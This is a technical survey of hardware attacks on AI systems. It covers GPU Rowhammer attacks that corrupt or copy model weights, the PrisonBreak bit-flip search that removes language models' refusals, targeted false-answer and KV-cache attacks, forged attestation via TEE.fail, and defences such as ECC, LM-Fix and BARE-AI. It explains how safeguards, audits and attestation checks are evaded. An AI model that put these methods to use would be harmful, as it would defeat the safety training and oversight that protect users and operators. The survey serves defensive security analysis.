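In the last row, the exponent rises from 14 to 30, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A neural network multiplies its weights by incoming values and adds up the results. An incoming value of 0.1 should contribute 0.05 to the sum, but with the altered weight it contributes about 3,277, which far outweighs the other terms. Later layers then compute with the wrong sum.

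The top exponent bit is 0 for every number between −2 and 2, which includes most weights in a typical network. To change that bit, an attacker therefore needs a memory cell that flips from 0 to 1, and most flips on the cards tested so far go in that direction.

### GPUHammer

Lin and colleagues attacked an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. It has 48 gigabytes of GDDR6, a type of memory made for graphics cards. They searched four memory banks, spending about 30 hours on each, and found eight bits they could flip. Six of these flipped from 0 to 1. The same search found no flips on an RTX 3080 in a laptop, which also uses GDDR6, or on an A100, a data-centre card that uses a different type called high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

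The attacker is another customer on the same card. The two customers' programs take turns on the processor, in slices of about a quarter of a second, while both programs' data stay in memory. The attacker can run ordinary programs but has no administrator rights. The attack works only if memory error correction is off and the victim's software immediately reuses memory that others have released. The attacker finds a weak cell in its own share of the memory, then releases the piece containing it so that the victim's weights end up there.

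The experiment tested the attack on five image classifiers, none of them a language model. They assign each picture one of 1,000 labels. The table shows the percentage of pictures that each classifier labelled correctly with its first answer.

| Image classifier | Before | After a flip in the top exponent bit | After a flip in a fraction bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66 | 0.10 | 56.64 |
| VGG16 | 72.22 | 0.08 | 72.20 |
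| ResNet50 | 80.26 | 0.08 | 80.24 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20 | 0.08 | 77.20 |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92 | 0.04 | 69.84 |

Random guessing would get about 0.1 per cent right, so flipping a single bit in the top exponent position made each model useless. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each with a different weight in the weak cell. With one of the flips, the models had lost over 99 per cent of their accuracy on average after only eight attempts. When the models stored their weights in 32 bits, none of the flips fell in the top exponent position, and the damage was limited.

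Neither an earlier audit nor a fingerprint of the file on disk would detect this damage, which exists only in memory and disappears when the server reloads the model. But anyone who used the damaged model would notice at once. GPUHammer is therefore mainly an attack on availability, because it makes a model useless without letting the attacker influence its answers. To influence them, an attacker would have to carefully choose which bits to flip, as other researchers have done to remove a language model's refusals.

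### From corrupted data to corrupted page tables

Three papers in 2026 describe attacks that use bit flips in page tables to reach other users' memory. A program uses virtual addresses, and a page table records which block of physical memory, or page, each one refers to. The hardware looks up the table when the program accesses memory. This keeps users' memory separate, because a program cannot reach a page that its table does not list.

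Nvidia cards keep these tables in the same graphics memory as everyone's data, so Rowhammer can flip bits in them too. In outline, the attacks work like this:

1. The attacker gets the card's driver, the software that manages the card, to place one of the attacker's own page tables on a weak memory cell.
2. A bit flip changes the address in one entry of that table, so that the entry points to a different page.
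3. The attacker arranges for that page to contain another page table. One of the attacker's virtual addresses now leads to a table that only the driver should be able to edit.
4. By editing this table with ordinary write operations, the attacker can list any page on the card and then read or change it.

After the flip, the attacker no longer needs to find a weak cell next to the target data. The hard part is placing the page tables, because the driver normally stores them well away from users' data. The attackers got around this by filling the area reserved for page tables until the driver had to put new ones among ordinary data.

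Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, also tested 25 cards for the weakness. They produced flips on 16 of 17 RTX A6000s but on none of the eight cards from Nvidia's newer Ada generation, which they attribute to better defences in the memory. Their method hammers the rows on both sides of the target and times the reads so that the built-in defence misses them. On one card, it produced 379 flips in four banks, compared with 11 for the GPUHammer method. Cards of the same model differed widely, from 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte. Only about 9 per cent of the flips were usable for the page-table attack, but there were so many flips that this hardly limits the attack. Once they had found a suitable weak cell, the attack took 63 seconds on average over 100 trials and gave them access to the computer's main memory as well as the card's.

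Wan's *GeForge* presents a variant that uses a single bit flip to change an entry one level higher in the hierarchy of tables, making it point to a page table forged by the attacker. The work also extended the attack to the RTX 3060, a consumer card. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* reports 1,171 flips for that card and 202 for the A6000, which the post calls the RTX 6000.

The third attack, *GPUBreach*, comes from the Toronto group (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026). They spent about 21 hours searching six banks of an A6000's memory and found 34 flips, nine of them usable. The attack itself then took 17 seconds on average. An attacker with this access could act fast enough to steal private keys that each stayed in graphics memory for less than a millisecond. The keys belonged to a victim program on the same card that was performing key exchanges, in which two computers agree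 on a secret key. The attacker recovered 44 keys from 1,000 exchanges.

### Taking over the whole computer

A GPU can read and write the computer's main memory as well as its own, and each page-table entry indicates which of the two it points to. An attacker who can edit the table can therefore redirect an entry to main memory. A safeguard against this is the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* describes as a hardware unit that controls which memory regions each device can access.

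| Attack | Cards with real bit flips | What the attacker gained | Did the IOMMU have to be off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | One RTX A6000 | Damage to another user's model | No, the attack stays on the card |
| GDDRHammer | 16 of 17 RTX A6000s | Reading and writing all graphics and main memory | Yes, for main memory |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 and RTX A6000 | Reading and writing graphics and main memory, administrator rights | Yes, for main memory |
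| GPUBreach | One RTX A6000 | Reading and writing all graphics memory, administrator rights | No |

According to Schneier, the IOMMU is off by default in the BIOS, the computer's start-up settings. An operator can switch on the IOMMU to stop GDDRHammer and GeForge from reaching main memory.

GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on, because the GPU must still be able to write to a few areas of main memory where it exchanges messages with its driver. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where Nvidia's driver used values from these areas without checking them. In their main example, the attacker forges a message whose stated length is too large. The driver then copies too much data and overwrites memory that the GPU could not have reached itself. The attacker eventually gets a root shell, which gives full control of the computer.

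On an inference server, that includes every prompt and answer. The attacker also no longer needs a GPU shared between customers, because any program with ordinary access to the GPU could take over a machine that belongs to a single user. An attacker might get such a program onto the machine through a stolen account or a tampered software package.

Lin and colleagues assumed that the attacker could discover by other means where the core of the operating system sits in memory. The attack also leaves the card unusable until someone resets it, which an alert operator might notice. The researchers confirmed the driver flaws on a laptop RTX 3080 and on an L4, a server card, but had to simulate the bit flips because neither card produced any. In their assessment, published with the paper, the conference reviewers raised the concern that the complete attack with real flips had worked on only one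 card.

The IOMMU does not protect a deployed model's weights, because it protects main memory and the weights are in graphics memory. An attacker who can edit the card's page tables can reach the weights whether the IOMMU is on or off.

### A tampered mathematics library and copied weights

Lin and colleagues used this access for two experiments on AI models. In one, they changed the code that multiplies the weights but left the weights themselves intact. This code is part of Nvidia's cuBLAS library, and a copy sits in graphics memory while a model runs. The library contained 5,436 branch instructions, where a program chooses between two paths. Changing branches at random achieved nothing in 1,000 attempts. A systematic search that took less than two hours found one branch whose removal reduced all five image classifiers from the GPUHammer experiment to about 0.1 per cent accuracy, down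 from between 57 and 80 per cent. The models kept running at nearly the same speed and still returned valid labels.

Lin and colleagues call this attack stealthy. A classifier that is wrong 999 times in 1,000 would soon be noticed, but an engineer would have trouble finding the cause. A check of the weights, even of the copy in graphics memory, would find every number correct, and users cannot normally see the code on the card. To detect the change, the operator would have to check the library's code in memory as well as the weights. The experiment did not include a language model. Language models also consist largely of matrix multiplications, but it is unknown whether changing this branch or another would have a similar effect on them. A change to the code that made answers slightly worse, or wrong only now and then, would be more worrying, but nobody has yet demonstrated one.

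In the other experiment, Lin and colleagues copied a language model's weights out of graphics memory while the model was answering requests on the card. They did this with versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, all open models with seven or eight billion weights. Copying the roughly 16 gigabytes took about a minute and a half. They then calculated simple statistics for each layer, such as the average weight and the share of zeros, and compared them with those of the known base models. The statistics matched the correct model family almost perfectly, even when the copied model had been trained further for a special purpose.

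All four models are public, so nothing secret leaked. The team used the copied weights to identify the model family and did not rebuild a working model from them. An attacker who wanted to steal a secret model would have to work out which block of memory belongs to which layer without a public version to compare against. That looks solvable for someone who already has all the weights. A larger model spread over several cards would be harder to steal, because the attacker would need access to all of them.

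A model-level audit cannot detect this theft, because copying changes neither the weights nor the model's answers.

### What error-correcting memory stops and what it costs

Nvidia mainly recommends switching on error-correcting code (ECC) memory. ECC stores extra bits calculated from the data. When the card reads the data, it repeats the calculation and compares the results. ECC can correct one flipped bit in a group, and can detect two but not correct them. Three or more flips in the same group can go unnoticed or lead ECC to "correct" the wrong bit.

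All eight GPUHammer flips were isolated, so ECC would have corrected them. All four attacks targeted GDDR6 cards, where ECC is normally off. Lin and colleagues list their attack as not applicable when ECC is on. Nobody has published a Rowhammer attack that succeeds on a graphics card with ECC enabled.

ECC's protection may not last. On ordinary processors, researchers have defeated ECC in three successive generations of memory by causing several flips in one group. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend ECC only as a stopgap, whereas Lin and colleagues, writing when only a handful of flips were known, judged it effective with reasonable overhead. Both assessments seem fair for their time. Three flips in one group are very unlikely when a card yields only eight, but thousands of flips per gigabyte give an attacker far more places to look for a group with several weak cells.

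On the A6000, ECC takes up about 6 per cent of the memory, or 3 of its 48 gigabytes. Lin and colleagues found that it slowed machine-learning tasks by 3 to 10 per cent. Providers that rent out cards therefore have less memory and speed to sell, which helps to explain why ECC is often off. In its work on GPUBreach, the Toronto team found two cloud companies that offered the A6000 and a smaller related card with ECC disabled by default. Tom's Hardware adds that some cards do not offer ECC.

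Other defences target particular steps of the attack. The driver could keep page tables strictly separate from users' data or place them at random, which would make the placement step much harder. It could also check the values it receives from the GPU, which would close GPUBreach's route into the operating system but leave graphics memory exposed. Removing the underlying weakness would require manufacturers to build better protection into the memory, such as a counter for each row that triggers an early refresh of its neighbours, but this would not help cards already in use.

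Dividing a card between customers more strictly may also help. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each customer a separate part of the memory, and its confidential-computing mode assigns whole cards to one protected virtual machine. The GPUHammer paper concludes that both would block its attack, because the attacker's data and the victim's would no longer share a bank. The GPUBreach paper lists the effect of both on its page-table attack as "unknown".

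### How exposed language models are

The biggest reason for caution about the severity of these attacks is that the large commercial language models mostly run on data-centre cards with high-bandwidth memory. According to Lin and colleagues, nobody had demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on such a card when GPUBreach appeared in May 2026.

These cards may still be vulnerable. In laboratory tests with special equipment, researchers have flipped bits in individual HBM2 chips, an earlier version of this memory, after about 20,000 activations. Cards such as the A100 and its successor, the H100, also have error correction inside the memory chips, which may have hidden single flips in the GPUHammer test. According to Lin and colleagues, Nvidia's security notice indicates that several generations of its GPUs may be affected, including Hopper and Blackwell, which are used in data centres. Tom's Hardware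 reported that attempts on cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7 graphics memory had also failed so far.

The proven risk is therefore mainly to people who run smaller models on GDDR6 workstation cards, for example a university department with a shared server or a start-up that rents part of a card. All of these attacks require running a program on the card, so someone who can only send prompts to a model cannot mount them directly.

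Lin and colleagues reported GPUHammer to Nvidia in January 2025 and later to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Nvidia confirmed the problem and asked them to hold back their code until August. After the GPUBreach report in November 2025, Nvidia said it might update its security notice, and Google paid the researchers a $600 reward. The paper records no reply from Amazon or Microsoft. When Hu and colleagues reported their findings, Nvidia again advised enabling ECC.

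The GPUHammer, GDDRHammer and GPUBreach papers describe experiments on the researchers' own machines or in isolated environments, and none mentions a real victim. This may be partly because the attacks take so much effort. Weak cells differ from card to card, so an attacker has to spend hours searching the card that the victim will use, whereas a stolen password often gives the same access in minutes. But the lack of known victims is only weak evidence that there are none. A flipped bit in a weight disappears when the server reloads the model, copying weights does not change the model's behaviour, and few operators would suspect their memory chips when a model starts giving bad answers.

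## Removing a model's refusals by changing a few bits: PrisonBreak

An attacker who carefully chooses which bits to flip can do subtler damage than GPUHammer did. In *PrisonBreak*, Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) used this approach to remove language models' trained refusals of requests for help with things like weapons or fraud. They flipped between 5 and 25 bits in each of ten open models, which then answered most of the harmful requests in a standard test. The models' scores on ordinary tests dropped only slightly.

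### Searching for the bits

A model with seven billion weights of 16 bits each has 112 billion bits, and flipping a random one usually makes no visible difference. The attacker looks for the few that matter on a private copy of the model, before touching the victim's machine. In general terms, the search works like this:

1. The attacker expresses the goal as a number, A. Here, A measures how unlikely the model is to give full answers to a set of harmful requests, so the attacker wants it to be low.
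2. The attacker ranks the weights by how strongly A responds to a small change in each one, and keeps the most influential weights as candidates.
3. For each candidate, the attacker flips a bit in the copy, measures the effect and undoes the flip.
4. The attacker makes the best flip permanent and starts again with the altered copy, until the model answers enough harmful requests.

The best flip must also do little other damage. If θ stands for the current weights and θᵢ for the same weights with bit i flipped, the attacker wants the lowest A(θᵢ) among the bits that satisfy

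U(θᵢ) − U(θ) < τ

U measures the model's error on ordinary requests, and τ is the largest increase the attacker accepts. Without this condition, the search often picked flips that also made the answers less coherent.

The search selects one flip at a time because flips interact. Two flips that each weaken refusals may not do so together, which Coalson and colleagues call the "bit-flip onion effect". When A was defined to cover only an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is", some altered models repeated "sure" over and over, and others agreed and then refused in the next sentence. The final definition also covers the harmful content.

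A plain search for 25 bits in the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 would take about 177 days on one Nvidia A40 card. The researchers cut this to about nine days by ruling out unpromising weights and bits early.

### Results with simulated flips

Much of the research on bit-flip attacks simulates the flips in software. Researchers load a model, change the chosen bits and test the result. This shows how the model would behave with those bits changed, but not that an attacker could change them. In real memory, only some cells are prone to flipping, and an attacker cannot choose where they are or in which direction they flip.

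The main PrisonBreak experiment is a simulation on ten models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, from the Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3, Tulu 3 and Qwen2 families. Coalson and colleagues sent each model 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts, and used a classifier to determine whether the answers were harmful. They measured ordinary performance with tinyBenchmarks, a small selection of questions from popular tests. The table compares PrisonBreak with other ways of removing refusals, averaged over the ten models.

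| Method | Harmful answers | Change in ordinary accuracy | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.1% | none | Nothing |
| GCG, a jailbreak that adds a suffix to each prompt | 51.9% | none | The prompt |
| Ortho, which erases an internal refusal signal | 79.8% | −0.2 points | 4.6 billion weights |
| An earlier bit-flip method, adapted to this goal | 67.3% | −15.5 points | 11 weights |
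| PrisonBreak | 89.6% | −2.3 points | 18 weights |

PrisonBreak's success rate ranged from 80.5 to 98.1 per cent. It was highest on the largest model, Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, which needed 18 bit flips, so size offered no protection. Models with more elaborate safety training needed somewhat more flips. The side effects varied, and accuracy on school mathematics fell by 5.6 points on average.

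The numerical format affected the attack's success more than the model's size did. When one Vicuna model stored its weights as 8-bit integers, the attack raised its share of harmful answers from 12 per cent to only 36.5 per cent. An 8-bit integer has a small fixed range, so flipping one bit cannot multiply a weight by tens of thousands, as it can in the 16-bit format.

A test of the live machine, unlike an audit before release, could reveal this attack quickly. Suppose an operator sends five harmful prompts and flags the machine if the model answers at least three. At the average rates in the table, and assuming independent answers, this test would flag 99 per cent of attacked machines and fewer than 1 per cent of unattacked ones. It works only if the prompts reach the attacked machine.

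A test of the model's internals could be less informative. Earlier research had found a direction in models' activations that indicates whether they will refuse a request, and Ortho works by erasing it. After PrisonBreak, the signal along this direction stayed close to its normal strength in a 13-billion-weight Vicuna model even though the model answered, so an auditor who monitored only that signal would see little wrong. Coalson and colleagues suspect that the flips strengthen activations associated with answering.

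It is less clear what an attacker gains. PrisonBreak adds little for someone who only wants dangerous information, because anyone with the weights of an open model can already remove its refusals on their own hardware, as Ortho does. It matters more if the attacker wants to harm other people who use the model, or the company that runs it. The bit flips also don't affect any separate program that screens prompts or answers. Coalson and colleagues consider such screening effective but computationally demanding.

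### Flipping the bits on a real graphics card

The team, which includes all three researchers who wrote GPUHammer, then carried out the attack with physical bit flips on an RTX A6000. They searched eight memory banks and found ten weak cells. Only two of these could change the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight from 0 to 1, which makes the weight much larger.

An attacker with only two weak cells can still make the 20 or so flips the attack needs by using the same cell repeatedly. When a shared card runs out of memory, some management software moves an idle customer's model to the computer's main memory and brings it back later. The altered weight keeps its wrong value during the move. The attacker can then get another part of the model loaded onto the same weak cell and flip another bit. The changes accumulate until the operator reloads the model completely.

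Coalson and colleagues used this method to attack one model from each of the five families, flipping 19 to 25 bits in each model. The attacked models gave harmful answers to between 69 and 91 per cent of the requests. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by 3.3 points on average, and by 6 points for the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.

This is much stronger evidence than a simulation. However, the attack needs the same conditions as GPUHammer, including a shared card with error correction off, and it also needs software that moves idle models as described.

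The attacker normally needs the victim model's weights to search for which bits to flip. But many companies adapt public models and keep only the adapted version secret, so Coalson and colleagues tested whether flips found on one model also work on a related model.

| Model used for the search | Model attacked | What they have in common | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
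| Tulu 3 8B, before its final safety training | Tulu 3 8B | Everything except the final training stage | 8.2% | 70.4% |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Llama 2 7B | Architecture and pre-training | 1.3% | 49.1% |
| Vicuna 7B v1.3 | Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Architecture | 18.2% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | Qwen2 7B | Training methods, but not size | 13.8% | 16.4% |

The flips worked well on closely related models and had almost no effect on the others. Keeping an adapted model secret therefore offers limited protection if attackers know which public model it was adapted from. A model that a company trained from scratch is much harder to attack this way.

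### Attacks that choose the answer

PrisonBreak changes a whole class of answers, whereas Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, tried to change only particular ones. They made three open models with 8 to 14 billion weights name the wrong first president of the United States and the wrong highest mountain. Their search resembles PrisonBreak's, but its goal is to make certain words more likely. It also requires every altered weight to stay between the smallest and largest weights already in its layer.

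This took between 3 and 14 flips, depending on the model and the numerical format. Plausible errors took the fewest flips. One flip made Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison, the ninth president, but it took eight to make it say "Sakiko", a Japanese name unrelated to the question.

The attack by Guo and colleagues probably damaged many factual answers as well as the two answers it was aimed at, although they describe its side effects as minor. In their own comparison, an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 scored 36 per cent on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, after this attack and 61 per cent after a PrisonBreak attack with 50 flips. The unaltered model presumably scored at least about as well as it did after PrisonBreak. On reading comprehension and mathematics, the model did slightly better after this attack than after PrisonBreak.

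The TFL team also searched older DDR3 processor memory, found about 5.5 million bits they could flip, and described how to place a model's weights on them. They report no separate results for physical flips, so the effects on the models were probably simulated. Large models also usually run from graphics memory, where weak cells are much rarer.

#### Attacking without the victim's weights

In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) attack a model without access to its weights or data and without computing gradients. The attacker needs to know only the model's architecture, and uses a public model with the same architecture to choose which weights to target. The attacker first looks for a layer that strongly changes the spread of the activations, then for large weights in that layer that receive large inputs. Flipping between 1 and 24 bits reduced the models to roughly random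 guessing on multiple-choice tests and made their text incoherent.

An attacker needs more knowledge to control which wrong answer a model gives. Almalky and colleagues had access to the test questions and used 2 to 10 bit flips to make three models pick option C 90 to 100 per cent of the time, whether or not C was correct. They report no hardware experiment.

The claim about secret weights needs some caution because the experiments, as described, used the same public models for the search and the attack, and varied only the tasks. They support the finding that the same flips ruin performance on many tasks, but they do not test a private model with different weights. The transfer results for PrisonBreak suggest that a shared architecture alone is not enough to remove refusals, though ruining a model may be easier.

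#### Corrupting the stored state of a conversation

*CacheTrap* (Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues, 2025) attacks the KV cache, where the server stores intermediate results for text it has already processed, and leaves the weights unchanged. Flipping a single bit in the cache just before the model answers steers that answer. The next request gets a fresh cache entry, so the model answers it normally.

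The researchers tested five open models that they had fine-tuned on questions with a few fixed answers, such as multiple-choice science questions. They found the vulnerable positions using the public versions of the models. One flip then produced the attacker's chosen answer in 97 to 100 per cent of cases. Steering a long written answer would probably be harder than changing a choice among a few labels. The attacker also has to find the right entry in memory and repeat the flip for every answer.

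Al Nahian and colleagues report that the attack also worked with a physical flip on an RTX A6000. On that card, the model took about 226 milliseconds to process a 512-token prompt and a flip took 23 to 32 milliseconds, so a flip could finish while the model was still processing the prompt. But they describe the flip inconsistently, identifying the target both as bit 15 of a 16-bit number and as its top exponent bit. Counting from zero, bit 15 is the sign bit and bit 14 is the top exponent bit. The one repeatable flip they document is at the position of a fraction bit, which would change the number by at most a quarter. The inconsistency may be a mistake in the write-up, but it leaves unclear which physical change steered the model.

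| Attack | What the attacker must know | Flips | Effect | Evidence with physical flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrisonBreak, by Coalson and colleagues | The weights, or those of a close relative | 5 to 25 | Harmful answers to 80–98% of requests in simulation, 69–91% on a card | Five models on one RTX A6000 |
| TFL, by Guo and colleagues | The weights | 3 to 14 | Chosen false answers to two questions | Weak bits found in processor memory, no separate results for models |
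| Invisible Hands, by Almalky and colleagues | The architecture and a public model that shares it; also test questions if the attacker wants to choose the answer | 1 to 24 | Near-random performance, or a preference for one option | None |
| CacheTrap, by Al Nahian and colleagues | The architecture and a public model that shares it | 1 for each answer | A chosen label in 97–100% of cases | Reported for one RTX A6000, with an inconsistent description |

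*Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) extends the technique to agents, systems in which a model carries out a task in several steps. It reports that its method outperforms earlier bit-flip attacks.

### Whether changed weights are easy to detect

A few well-chosen bit flips change a model's weights without leaving visible zeros or a sudden jump in the model's error. Banerjee and Aarne claim that direct changes to weights are easy to detect, but their claim is based on crude edits, which do leave one of these signs.

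PrisonBreak lowered average accuracy from 61.6 to 59.3 per cent. Suppose a tester runs a benchmark before and after the attack, with fresh questions each time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop, at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, the tester needs this many questions in each run:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates, and n is about 7,300. A routine check with a few hundred questions would probably miss the drop in accuracy. A test for refusals would detect the attack with five prompts, as calculated above, but a tester who did not know the attacker's goal might not ask the right questions, such as one about the first president in the case of TFL.

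An operator could instead look for weights with implausible values. Coalson and colleagues tested a defence of this kind, which clips each weight to its layer's original range before the model generates text. Across three models, it reduced the attack's success rate from 87.2 to 9.6 per cent, about the level of untouched models. But when they limited the search to flips that stayed within that range, the success rate rose to 70.2 per cent. TFL applies the same limit from the start. Two other defences, which change how the model processes requests or chooses its words, also worked at least partly at first, but failed against an attacker who took them into account.

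Comparing the weights with the originals avoids this problem, because a changed value differs from the original even if it looks plausible. But the comparison has to cover the place where the change happened.

| What the attacker changes | How long the change lasts | Check of the file on disk | Check of the weights in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model file | Until someone replaces the file | Finds it | Finds it, if the reference comes from the original file |
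| The weights in memory | Until the server reloads the model | Misses it | Finds it |
| The KV cache | Until the server discards that entry | Misses it | Misses it |

Banerjee and Aarne are therefore right about direct changes to the file, as long as someone checks it. Their claim holds for bit flips in memory only if the operator also checks the model while it runs.

### Checking the weights during operation

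An operator could regularly compare every weight in memory with the original, but Coalson and colleagues note that existing methods for protecting the whole model have high overhead. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check with less overhead that uses the model itself. At installation, the model processes a fixed test text of about 200 tokens, and the system stores the last layer's output. The model later processes the same text again, and if the output differs at all, something has changed.

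This works because the effect of a flip usually spreads through the later layers to the output. The method detected more than 94 per cent of single flips and nearly all cases with several flips, and it slowed the models by about 1 to 7.7 per cent. After finding an error, it can locate and repair up to 50 changed weights in each layer, using stored data that take up 1.9 to 5 per cent of the model's memory. The repair is more than 100 times faster than reloading the whole model.

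The single-flip tests used random flips. Flips strong enough to remove refusals should be easier to detect, because the comparison is exact and does not depend on whether the output looks reasonable. An attacker who knew the test text could look for flips that leave the test result unchanged, but it would have to match the original to the last digit.

The test requires an exact match, but the same weights can give slightly different numbers on another chip or in a different batch, as the research on hardware-triggered backdoors showed. The operator therefore has to run the test under the same conditions each time, or healthy machines will raise false alarms. The stored numbers and the program that compares them must also be out of the attacker's reach, because an attacker with full control of the machine, as in GPUBreach, could alter both.

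In the basic design, the system tests the model after each request, before it releases the answer. Checking only every few hours could leave many altered answers undetected until the next check, because a Rowhammer flip takes a fraction of a second. Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that less frequent checks can also suffice because Rowhammer is slow, and cite the 30 hours per memory bank in the GPUHammer experiments. But those hours went into finding weak cells, which an attacker can do in advance. Even a check after every request would probably miss CacheTrap, because the test text has its own entries in the KV cache.

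*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) builds the check into the chip. Small counters record statistics about each layer's activations during normal use, such as how many are zero and how widely they vary. A compact detector, trained in advance, decides whether these statistics look normal. If they don't, the system identifies the layers that deviate most and resets their unusual weights to typical values.

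This method detected between 74 and 95 per cent of attacks on language models, compared with up to 98 per cent on image models. It increased energy use by less than 3 per cent, chip area by less than 4 per cent and response time by about 10 per cent. These overheads stay the same however many bits the attacker flips, whereas error-correcting memory needs more extra bits to correct more errors. But the method only partly restored language models, and an operator would need new chips to use it.

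The counters measure activity during real requests rather than a separate test, so they could in principle also detect a corrupted KV cache. But Rahaman and colleagues designed and tested the system for changes to weights, and a single brief bit flip may change the statistics too little to detect.

On existing cards, LM-Fix could catch many of the flips that get past error-correcting memory. Operators can also reload their models regularly from a checked file. This removes any flips in the weights and forces the attacker to flip the bits again, although the attacker can still use the same list of useful bits and weak cells.

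## Reading secrets from memory and network traffic: TEE.fail and Whisper Leak

A model-level audit cannot detect attacks that only read data, such as the copying of weights from graphics memory. Two attacks from late 2025 get around encryption without breaking it by reading secrets through a side channel, an unintended signal, such as timing or packet size, that reveals private data. In TEE.fail, the attacker taps the wiring inside a server, while in Whisper Leak, the attacker watches the internet connection between a user and a chatbot.

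### A probe between processor and memory

A trusted execution environment on a server processor keeps data unencrypted only inside the chip. The processor encrypts what it sends to main memory, which sits on separate plug-in modules, and decrypts what comes back. Someone who can open the server can insert a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its socket. A logic analyser can then record the encrypted traffic while the server keeps running.

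In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such equipment. Theirs cost less than $1,000. They bought the parts second-hand and assembled the interposer with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

Earlier attacks had also tapped this connection. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021) describes Membuster, an attack that recovered the English words users had looked up in a protected dictionary program by recording only the memory addresses the program used. In 2025, two teams attacked servers that use the older DDR4 memory. According to Intel, the WireTap team passively recorded encrypted data, while the Battering RAM team redirected memory accesses and could read and write protected memory at will. Keysight (2025), a maker of measuring instruments, says the two teams' interposers cost $50 to $1,000.

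TEE.fail extended WireTap's method to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated it on fifth-generation Intel Xeon Scalable and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel's security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), also lists fourth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors.

### Why equal data look equal

The weakness is that the encryption is deterministic. The encrypted block C depends only on a secret key K, the memory address a and the content m:

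C = E(K, a, m)

If the processor writes the same content to the same address twice, the same encrypted block crosses the wires twice. Suppose a program stores 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes" at a fixed address. An observer sees a different encrypted block for each value. Once the observer knows what one block means, they can read every later answer without the key.

Adding a value that changes with every write would prevent this. Intel's earlier protection for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it covered at most 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel changed the design to cover up to a terabyte on servers. Even a small language model, with seven billion 16-bit weights, takes up about 14 gigabytes, which is more than the earlier design could protect.

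The observer's dictionary of known blocks works only for data with few possible values. Prompts and weights have too many possible values for an attacker to list in advance. A signing key does too, but the calculation that uses it breaks it into small pieces, each with few enough possible values to list.

### From repeated blocks to a signing key

To sign an attestation, the processor multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by a secret number k, which is new for each signature. The signing program saves time by first filling a table with multiples of the point. It then cuts k into short pieces and uses the value of each piece to look up an entry in the table. If the pieces are four bits long, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k has 64 pieces.

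The attack follows the same steps:

1. As the program fills the table, the attacker records which encrypted block belongs to which entry.
2. When the program fetches an entry, the attacker recognises its block and learns one piece of k.
3. After the last piece, the attacker knows all of k.

In the common signature scheme ECDSA, k is enough to calculate the permanent private key d:

d = (s·k − h) / r

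The values r and s make up the signature, and h is a digital fingerprint of the signed message. All three are available to anyone who receives the statement. The division is modular, meaning it works with remainders. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signing operation to extract an Intel attestation key.

An Intel server needs at least eight memory modules for these protections, and the probe could observe only one of the 16 channels to them. The researchers therefore changed the operating system so that the relevant data passed through that channel. They also forced the processor to fetch the data from memory instead of its internal cache, and controlled the protected program's progress so that the recording started at the right moment. An attacker therefore needs administrator rights as well as physical access. Trusted execution environments are supposed to withstand a hostile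 administrator, so the physical access is the only requirement outside the threats they are designed to stop.

The extracted key belongs to a small Intel program that all SGX and TDX attestation depends on. Intel's SGX protects individual programs, and its TDX protects whole virtual machines. The attacked machine had every security update and Intel's best trust status, "UpToDate".

On AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, the team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, inside a protected virtual machine. Attackers had previously carried out a similar attack without a probe, by using the host's software to read encrypted memory. AMD responded with a feature that hides the encrypted memory from that software, but the feature does not hide the signals on the wires from a probe.

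### What a dishonest host can claim

With the stolen key, a host can sign a statement that any software it runs is in a protected environment. The key can also sign such statements for other computers, so an attacker could buy a server, extract its key at leisure and use it to vouch for machines with no protection.

A customer who wants to run a private model on a GPU relies on two attestations, one from the processor for the virtual machine and one from Nvidia for the GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's attestation and presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They tested this on two applications built with Phala Network's dstack toolkit, one of which was a front end for a language model. Both applications passed Nvidia's check while their workloads ran without any protection.

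According to ACM Queue, the protected mode on an H100 stops the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, from reading the GPU's memory. With the mode off, the hypervisor has full access to that memory and the main memory. A host that left it off could read every prompt and answer while the customer's software reported a successful check.

The host could also name an audited model in the statement and run a different one, which would defeat any audit protocol that depends on attestation.

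Model owners are also at risk, because an attacker with a forged attestation might obtain the decryption key for the weights from the key server in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design. Chuang and colleagues do not report stealing a model's weights. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes a similar attack outside AI, in which the WireTap researchers used a forged attestation to join the test version of the Secret Network blockchain and received its secret seed.

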